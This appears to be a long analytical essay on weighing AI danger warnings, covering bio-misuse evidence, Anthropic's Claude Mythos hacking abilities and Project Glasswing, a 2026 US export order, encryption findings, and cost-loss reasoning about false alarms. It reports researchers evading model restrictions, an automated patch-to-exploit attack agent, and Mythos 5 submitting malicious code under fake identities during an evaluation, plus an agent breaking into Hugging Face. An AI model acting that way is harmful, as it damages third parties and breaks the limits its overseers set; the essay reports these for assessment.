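No large-scale biological attack using AI is publicly known. That is reassuring, but it is very weak evidence about whether the forecasts are right. If the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic were 0.3%, the chance of three years without one would be 99.1%. If the risk were five times as high, the chance would still be 95.6%. After three years without an epidemic, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should think the lower one 51% likely.

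There is more evidence about attempts. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it had stopped researchers from using its models for work that could have helped with biological weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The researchers had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic was unsure what they intended. One had asked for help with a grant application. These researchers were already trained, whereas Amodei's main concern in 2023 was that AI would give many people without such training the ability to make biological weapons.

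British officials still describe that danger as a possibility. In October 2026 the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, warned that extremist groups could use AI to develop biological weapons, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) adds that the government's AI Security Institute had found that models were better at answering biology questions but still had trouble completing a design task from start to finish.

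Amodei's forecast is hard to score because it applied only if guardrails were not put in place, and Anthropic and OpenAI did put them in place. The laboratory trial comes closest to testing what would have happened without them, since it used models without their filters and took place almost exactly two years after he spoke. Models did not fill in all the missing pieces for novices at that point, so the early end of his range was wrong for novices. The later end is undecided, because nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size using the models of 2026.

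## Testing a danger claim from outside: Claude Mythos and the 2026 restrictions

Amodei offered the details behind his biological forecast only in private, so outsiders could not check them. Anthropic's April 2026 claim about hacking was much easier to test, because a program's maintainers can confirm whether it has a flaw. Anthropic also let the British government and dozens of organisations try the model, Claude Mythos. Two months later the US government restricted that model's successors without publishing its evidence.

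### Withheld in April, restricted in June

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a computer or take control of it. This skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". The company had no plans to release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

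| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public and starts Project Glasswing |
| Week of 8 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners only |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 30 June | The department lifts the order |
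| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three levels of access to its strongest models for security professionals |

The June order was an export control, but it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Fortune (2026), the company argued that it had to disable the models for all users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

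The letter gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Asokan's *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (2026) gives the same reason for the order. Anthropic said other public models could also find everything this method revealed. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

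That reason would not explain why the order included Mythos 5, which was available only to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It also would not explain why the order restricted access by nationality. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while Anthropic's foreign engineers could not.

It is also unclear what changed in 18 days. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 30 June said a licence was "no longer required". When Fable 5 returned, some routine work, including coding and debugging, went to the older Opus 4.8, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). That may have been part of a settlement. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI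 to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Officials have not published a measure that Fable 5 exceeded on 12 June and met on 30 June. Unlike the MTOPS limits, which used a poor measure of danger, this order had no public measure, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was a false alarm.

### Real flaws, often less serious than rated

In its April warning, Anthropic claimed that Mythos finds serious software flaws, that it does so far better than other tools, and that releasing it widely would cause great harm. The evidence is strongest for the first claim.

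*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for software flaws. Engineers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave Mythos a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Another copy of the model then judged whether the report was real and important.

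Mythos's best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Computers number the data they exchange so that the sender can resend whatever gets lost. An attacker could crash the machine by sending a carefully chosen number that satisfied two conditions that should never both be true. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

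Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld their details. For some of them, it published hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from its reports on the flaws. Nobody can work out a report from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check whether the two match. A match can prove that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious.

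For seriousness, outsiders have to rely on people who have seen the reports. Three groups have rated them.

| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors hired by Anthropic, by April | 198 reports | Same severity as the model's rating in 89% |
| Mostly independent security firms, by May | 1,752 findings the model rated high or critical | 90.6% real, 62.4% high or critical |
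| Software maintainers, after about five months | Findings with ratings from both Claude and the maintainer | 51.3% high or critical, against 91.5% by Claude's rating |

The May figures come from an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). The maintainers' ratings come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck. The groups looked at different findings, so the table doesn't measure a decline. Still, the maintainers, who knew the software best, considered the smallest share serious. They are more likely to know whether an attacker could reach a faulty piece of code, although some may also be reluctant to call their own work dangerous.

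Maintainers' experiences have varied. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data-transfer program, received five reports. Three were false positives, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a vulnerability.

Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its findings are real, because Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). But those 247 are only 9% of the ledger's 2,736 findings, which so far fits the claim. Maintainers had not fixed most of the rest, and some of those may also turn out to be mistakes.

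Mythos finds many serious flaws. The May review alone confirmed 1,094 of them in open-source software. The headline totals are much less reliable. Only about a tenth of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had counted after about five months had reached the ledger.

### A short lead, mostly in writing exploits

Anthropic had much better evidence for a large advance in writing exploits than for one in finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs on web pages. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. In a separate test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos took full control of ten fully patched targets and Opus 4.6 of none. Both tests compared Mythos only with Anthropic's own earlier models.

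Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently compared Mythos with other models on a simulated company network it built, called The Last Ones. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

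Anthropic's lead over other companies was short. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (5 May 2026) reported that Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, and already questioned that estimate. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as many as the version of Mythos that AISI had tested first.

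A newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models on The Last Ones. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three times or fewer in about a quarter of such ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in another quarter. But on this measure, at least, Anthropic's forecast of its own lead was wrong by five months or more. That weakens the case for withholding a model, because the delay gives defenders only as much time as rivals need to catch up.

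AISI's shorter tasks show how quickly a test can stop being useful. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend predicted. The six longest tasks in the set would each take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos completed them on every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail.

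The best-known challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight small or cheap models a function from the FreeBSD operating system that contained one of Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). But AISLE had picked out the function and told the models what it did, while Mythos had searched through the code itself. Only one of the eight fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

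A reader then asked whether the models could tell that the FreeBSD function was sound after programmers had repaired it. AISLE showed the repaired version to six models, three times each. Five of the six reported a flaw at least once, and 12 of the 18 answers were wrong. If a tool with that error rate checked 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, it would flag the faulty one and about 666 sound ones. The true figure could be lower, because ordinary code may be easier to clear than a function that has just been repaired. One reader in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding the needle in a haystack.

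Fort acknowledges that the test did not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw unaided. In AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, small models scanned whole codebases without being told where to look. They found the FreeBSD flaw again, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This answers much of the objection about finding flaws unaided, but not the one about exploiting them.

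The security writer Bruce Schneier went further than AISLE. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it. He is probably right that a good search system with cheaper models can find many of the same flaws. But Firefox's tenfold increase suggests that Mythos was an improvement over what Mozilla had been using. In April, Mythos was also clearly better than other models at writing exploits, the skill that matters most to an attacker.

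### What attackers have done since

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public without safeguards, so nobody has observed whether such a release would cause the great harm Anthropic warned about. AISI's simulations could not settle the question, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI could conclude only that Mythos was able to attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

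Sceptics can point to what attackers did in the first half of the year. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, traced 1,061 published flaws found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the same share as for all flaws. Glasswing accounted for 126 published flaws, one of which attackers had exploited. The number of newly published flaws had risen by 45% over the previous six months, but the number of newly exploited flaws by only 10%. Garrity concluded that the technology was "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", although he did not think the risk was imaginary.

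His count is good evidence that publishing so many flaws did not set off a wave of attacks. It is weaker evidence about attackers who use AI, because it covers flaws that defenders found and reported. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to publish it. The data also stop in June, before Fable 5's return.

Later figures look worse. In 2025, Google counted a monthly average of eight zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew of them. The monthly average was 11 earlier in 2026, and the count for August was 22, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. One month's figure doesn't establish a trend, and investigators may also have got better at noticing such attacks.

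The attack in Otto's headline used a system that Google calls exploit_agent. It watches for security updates to common software, works out the flaw from each change, writes an exploit and launches it, all without human involvement. Google found signs that it was aimed at French websites. The system combined leading commercial models with models the attackers ran themselves, and Otto reports no link to Mythos.

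*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists 80 attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases, so the share rose from 16% to 45%. These counts cover only attacks that people noticed and reported. Of the 289 cases since 2023, 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. The list includes voice-cloning frauds as well as break-ins.

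Some individual cases are serious. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, four of which succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). In another AI-assisted attack, intruders planted hidden controls on three servers at an internet provider within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). But the security company Recorded Future (2026) found that AI mostly helped attackers do what they were already doing in the first half of 2026.

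Some of the harm came from models that companies and governments were testing. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a software-sharing site, during an AISI evaluation in July. That summer, an OpenAI agent also broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic's April warning was mainly about attackers getting hold of such a model. Keeping a model from the public does not stop it from causing harm during testing.

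The evidence supports Anthropic on the direction of events. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). Google described the first fully automated attack five months later. But "severe" fallout has no number or date attached, and an attack on a few websites or a provider's servers falls far short of it. Fable 5 had safeguards, so it doesn't show that an unrestricted release would have been harmless. The claim about great harm remains undecided.

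### What early patching may have prevented

A patch prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found the flaw and users install the patch first. There is some evidence that others would have found these flaws. Garrity noticed 18 that programmers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If maintainers or other researchers could find the same flaws, criminals could too.

The second condition has been harder to meet. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. That count was early, since Anthropic normally allows 90 days for a fix, but some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to slow down. After about five months, the ledger listed 202 fixed findings of any severity in 113 projects, while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixed findings, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures.

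VulnCheck partly tests what would have happened without the patches by keeping deliberately vulnerable computers online as decoys and watching who attacks them. It saw attackers use the one Glasswing flaw with confirmed exploitation. This suggests attackers did not want most of the others, at least by July. They may have ignored some of them because so many users had already installed the patch.

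Patching also creates a danger, because exploit_agent uses updates to find the flaws they fix. Each patch therefore helps the agent's operators attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In October, programmers fixed two flaws in PHP, a language used by many websites, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, though most did not work. Early patching probably protected users whose software updates automatically, but it may have left people who update slowly worse off for a while.

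The largest benefit could be in the partners' own products, where Anthropic says Mythos helped find more than ten thousand serious flaws by May. Outsiders can check very little of that. Mozilla's 271 fixes are the clearest public example, and nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have used.

### Published and unpublished findings on encryption

In late 2026 AI produced two sets of findings about encryption, and outsiders could check one far more fully than the other. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems.

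Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside specialists. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the same day as the papers. The panel found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the lattice standards now in use than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach.

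The attack matters because it runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. In a hypothetical example, an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ n)³.

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁵¹² steps |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
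| 1,048,576 | 2 to the power of 1,048,576 | 2 to the power of 8,000 |

The new attack is far slower at the smallest size and far faster at the largest. The real standards fall in the range where it is slower. Engineers had assumed that making the problems larger would add a lot of security, but the attack makes that much less effective. The panel expected others to improve the attack, and advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant methods, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine methods based on different mathematics.

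On 3 December NIST (2026) issued its own statement on what recent research meant for encryption security. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) and *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) both reported a theoretical result that did not threaten current systems. Anyone who thinks the panel underestimated the risk can read the proofs and recalculate how much computation an attack would take.

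The other findings remain secret. On 2 December three US government bodies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Yet the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

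Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. Both companies had planned to replace their own encryption in several years' time, but were moving the date up to the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse.

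The companies' haste is better evidence than the official wording that the weaknesses are real, since replacing encryption early is expensive. But outsiders don't know which systems are weak or how much computing an attacker would need, so they can't check either the warning or the reassurance. American officials also sounded reassuring about DES in the 1990s, shortly before the EFF built a machine that broke it.

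Publishing a working attack before people can replace the encryption could do a lot of damage, so secrecy is reasonable for now. The secrecy probably won't last, because two companies made such discoveries independently within months, and a third could do the same without telling anyone. In the meantime, an outside panel could review the findings confidentially, much as CIRG's members saw the lattice results two weeks early. Hashes could later prove what the companies knew and when.

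### How a hosted model differs from PGP

The June order resembles the export rules that American officials once applied to PGP, the free encryption program. Both treated software as something that could threaten national security in foreign hands. But PGP was a file that anyone with a copy could run and duplicate, so the government could investigate Phil Zimmermann but couldn't take the program back. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, so the company could switch it off for hundreds of millions of people soon after receiving a letter.

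A company that hosts a model also has controls that Zimmermann did not have over PGP. It can change the model after release, as Anthropic did when it moved some of Fable 5's coding work to Opus 4.8. It can keep records of what people ask and cut off anyone who misuses the model. It can also give different customers different abilities. Under Anthropic's October programme, security professionals can apply for access with fewer blocks.

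Restricting a flaw-finding model also affects defenders differently from restricting encryption. Encryption protects only the people who use it, so anyone who couldn't get PGP went without its protection. With a flaw-finding model, one engineer at Mozilla can fix a browser for all its users. Glasswing could therefore keep much of the defensive benefit while limiting access to about 50 organisations. It could not keep all of the benefit, because small companies have flaws in their own software that nobody else is likely to look for.

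The comparison with PGP fits better when the target is a capability rather than one company's product. By 1996 anyone abroad could get 128-bit encryption, even if the US government restricted a particular program. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that GPT-5.5 and other public models could already do what had alarmed officials about Fable 5. If so, the order against that product left the ability available. AISLE found its FreeBSD flaws with models that anyone can download, and the operators of exploit_agent ran some of their models on their own machines. A model is also a file, so a thief can copy it or its developer can publish it. Once a downloadable model matches Mythos, an export order will have no more effect on the copies than the rules of the 1990s had on PGP.

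## Deciding whether to act on an uncertain warning

Governments and companies nearly always have to decide on a restriction before anyone knows whether the danger is real. If they wait for proof, they may act too late, but if they act on every warning, they will restrict many harmless products. The cost-loss rule is a simple way to decide. It compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent.

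### The cost-loss rule

The rule needs four quantities:

- p, the chance of serious harm without the restriction
- L, the loss if that harm comes
- e, the share of the loss that the restriction prevents
- C, the cost of the restriction, including the civilian uses it sacrifices

Without a restriction, the expected loss is pL. With one, society pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L, because the restriction prevents only part of the harm. Restricting is therefore cheaper if

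C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p × e × L > C

The break-even chance of harm is C/(eL), where C is the cost of a restriction, e is the share of the harm it would prevent, and L is the cost of the harm. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion and would prevent a quarter of a $200 billion harm. The break-even chance is then 1/(0.25 × 200), or 2%. Fifty such restrictions would cost $50 billion. If one of the 50 dangers is real, the restriction on it saves $50 billion, so the restrictions can be worth their cost even with 49 false alarms for each real danger.

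People often leave out e, the share of the loss that acting on a warning prevents. An online essay, *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a needless alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth accepting for each real one. That assumes a shout always saves the whole flock. If it saves only a quarter of the sheep, the limit falls to 24.

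### Restrictions that prevent little

The table keeps C at 1 and L at 200 and makes the restriction progressively harder to enforce.

| Share of harm prevented (e) | Break-even chance of harm | False alarms worth bearing per true one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 49 |
| 5% | 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.2% | None | None |

In the last row, the restriction causes a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 0.4, even if the harm is certain without it. Evidence that a danger is real helps estimate p and L, but it can't justify a restriction that hardly affects the people who pose the danger. The 1990s limits on encryption keys had this weakness.

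A restriction can do harm if it takes a tool away from defenders. Suppose it prevents 25% of the loss by hindering attackers, but defenders would have used the same tool to prevent 15%. The net value of e is then 10%, and the break-even chance rises from 2% to 5%. If defenders would have prevented more than 25%, e is negative and no chance of harm is high enough to justify the restriction.

### Repetition, irreversible harm and disagreement

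The small costs of repeated warnings add up. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* puts the time Americans spent under tornado warnings from 1996 to 2004 at 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion. But if fifty restrictions are each worth their cost, they are also worth it together, so repetition changes the rule only when one decision affects the next. Suppose that each false alarm makes people a little less willing to comply, so that e falls by one percentage point for the next ten decisions, each with a 5% chance of harm. This adds a cost of 10 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 200 = 1, which doubles the total cost of a false alarm and raises the break-even chance from about 2% to about 4%.

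The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing 20,000 as equal to a certain loss of 200. A society that could never recover from the larger loss might reasonably accept a certain loss of more than 200 to avoid the risk. Officials can usually lift a restriction later, which is a reason to lean towards restricting. But the effects of a restriction can outlast it, as those of the encryption limits did.

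People disagree about p and L, sometimes by a factor of a hundred. If half of a panel of experts puts the chance of harm at 0.1% and the other half at 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, well above the 2% break-even. The geometric average, which multiplies the estimates and takes a root, is only 1%. Whether to act therefore depends on which average is used, and neither is obviously right.

An official who declines to restrict is acting as if p were below the break-even chance, C/(eL). This is true even if, as some critics argue, nobody can put a meaningful number on a new kind of harm because there is no record to check it against. Calculating the break-even chance first shows how precise the estimate of p needs to be. If the break-even chance is 10% and everyone thinks p is higher, the decision is the same whether p is 20% or 60%.

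People can also disagree about whether to act because they have different amounts to lose. One reader of the wolf essay pointed out that a wolf might be a hundred times as bad as a false alarm for the shepherd, but only ten times as bad for his neighbours. A twentieth false alarm may still be worthwhile for the shepherd, but his neighbours have good reason to stay at home, and then nobody comes for the twenty-first. Companies and the public are in a similar position when companies pay for a safeguard and the public would suffer most of the harm.

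### The value of waiting

An official deciding whether to restrict something permanently can usually also restrict it briefly while somebody investigates. Suppose C, L and e are the same as before, but the chance of harm is 1%, which is too low to justify a permanent restriction. Suppose also that a test lasting a tenth of the period would show for certain whether the danger is real, and that costs and harm build up evenly over time.

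| Decision | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Restrict throughout | 2.50 |
| Release and never restrict | 2.00 |
| Restrict during the test, then lift the restriction if the danger is not real | 1.61 |
| Release during the test, then restrict if the danger is real | 1.56 |

In the third row, the short restriction always causes a loss of 0.1. In the 1% of cases where the danger is real, the rest of the restriction adds a loss of 0.9 and the harm it fails to prevent adds 150, so the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.01 × 150.9.

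The fourth option is slightly better, but it works only if the developer can withdraw the product, as it can with a model that runs on its own servers. A developer can't withdraw a model it has published as a file, so in that case waiting is the best remaining option. A pause can therefore make sense for a product that anyone could copy, even when the chance of harm is too low to justify a lasting ban.

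This holds only if the test can change the decision. If the test is inconclusive and the official releases the product anyway, the total is 2.05, which is worse than releasing it at once. Waiting before each release for a test as slow as the laboratory trial of AI help for novices would come close to a permanent restriction.

Most pauses will also look unnecessary afterwards, even if officials choose them well. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, considers someone who gives a new risk a 10% chance of being disastrous. If much better information arrives, there is about a 90% chance that it will make this person less worried. Garfinkel adds that people will stay worried about risks that are hard to analyse, because the reassuring information never arrives. A worry may therefore have lasted only because nobody could investigate the risk.

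### Trading false alarms for misses

Regulators who use a threshold have to choose how much evidence to demand. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, separates that choice from the quality of the evidence.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 50 are dangerous. All 1,000 take the same test, and scores follow a bell curve around an average of 50 points for the harmless systems and 65 for the dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The scores overlap, so any cutoff misclassifies some systems. The regulator restricts every system that scores above the cutoff. Each restriction causes a loss of 1, and each dangerous system left unrestricted causes a loss of 200. The last two columns show the loss prevented minus the loss from all the restrictions.

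| Cutoff | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems restricted | Net benefit if e = 25% | Net benefit if e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 799 | 1,651 | −349 |
| 50 | 3 | 475 | 1,828 | −52 |
| 60 | 15 | 151 | 1,564 | 164 |
| 70 | 35 | 22 | 713 | 113 |

If restrictions prevent a quarter of the harm, the best of these cutoffs is 50, although 91% of the systems it restricts are harmless. If they prevent only 5%, the regulator should require stronger evidence by using 60. Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous systems, whereas a better test could reduce both kinds of error. If dangerous systems averaged 75 points on it instead of 65, a cutoff of 60 would miss 3 of them instead of 15, with no more false alarms.

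The US National Weather Service appears to have traded some detection for fewer false alarms in its tornado warnings. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, analysed its record from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes warned of in advance rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011, apparently in part because radar improved. In 2011 tornadoes devastated several places, including Joplin, Missouri, and there were calls for fewer false alarms. From 2012 the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings with no tornado) fell, but detection also fell, to about 50% in 2013–2016.

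Brooks and Correia conclude that the forecasters' skill had hardly changed and that they were demanding more evidence before issuing a warning. In their model, cutting the false-alarm ratio by one percentage point at the error rates of the time lowers the detection rate by about two points. The extra misses were mostly weak tornadoes, and forecasters had also begun issuing shorter warnings, which explains part of the drop in detection. Accepting more misses to get fewer false alarms may still have been sensible. But Brooks and Correia knew of no research on how much harm each kind of error does, so it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated that it was.

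### Whether people stop listening

The usual argument for avoiding false alarms is that people will ignore the next warning. Some people do respond this way. After repeated false alarms from a dam siren in the American town of Carnation, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Tornado warnings allow a broader test, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and that share varies from place to place.

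*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter (2009), compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, with other factors held constant. The analysis measured casualties but not behaviour, so something else about those places could explain the difference.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what people had actually done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds of taking any action by about 18%. However, only 11% of the sampled households responded, and because the false-alarm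 ratio is a county figure, the 804 households have at most 17 different ratios among them.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously also notice when nothing happens. The surveys relied on people's memories of past warnings. False alarms were also so common in the region that a few more might have made little difference. Roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false.

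People in both surveys had little idea how often warnings were wrong, which is a problem for the simple story that false alarms erode trust. Lim and colleagues' respondents put the false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, when the true figure for their counties was about 87%. Nearly two-thirds of Trainor and colleagues' respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10. People can't consciously lose trust over errors they don't notice, but the errors they do notice seem to matter. *False Alarms and Missed Events*, a 2015 regional survey by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, found that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that those with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning.

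People also don't count errors the way forecasters do. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed, while 35% described a warning issued without good cause. In a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* found that most accepted a flood warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level or overflowed. People may lose much less trust in a warner after a near miss than after a baseless alarm.

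### Experiments with advice and probabilities

Laboratory experiments can control how many false alarms people see. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students decide each day whether to salt a town's roads. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 354 players took part, salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Under the cost-loss rule, players should therefore salt whenever the chance of frost is above 20%, which leads to many false alarms.

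Players followed the advice less when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. Lowering the false-alarm rate slightly below the normal level made no significant difference, and a very low rate led to worse decisions. Telling players the probability of frost improved both their compliance and their decisions, and helped more than reducing false alarms.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss, some saw only a recommendation, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. When protection cost 75 tokens, most players usually took the risk. In rounds where they should have paid, players who saw the probability did so 88% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only the recommendation. False alarms reduced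 compliance in both groups, but more among players without the probability. A second experiment found little evidence that explaining how the recommendations worked could replace giving the probability.

Bare recommendations did better when the right choice was what players would have done anyway, with 86% of choices correct, compared with 81% when players were given a probability. People who warn about new technology are usually asking others to change what they are doing, so the first result is more relevant.

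### Blame for the person who warns

False alarms can also discourage people from giving warnings. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a virus that would kill millions and could recommend a $10 billion vaccine that would prevent all the harm. By the cost-loss rule, the vaccine is worth buying if the outbreak would cost more than $200 billion. Participants rated their willingness to warn at 4.56 out of 7 if they had to give their names, and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous.

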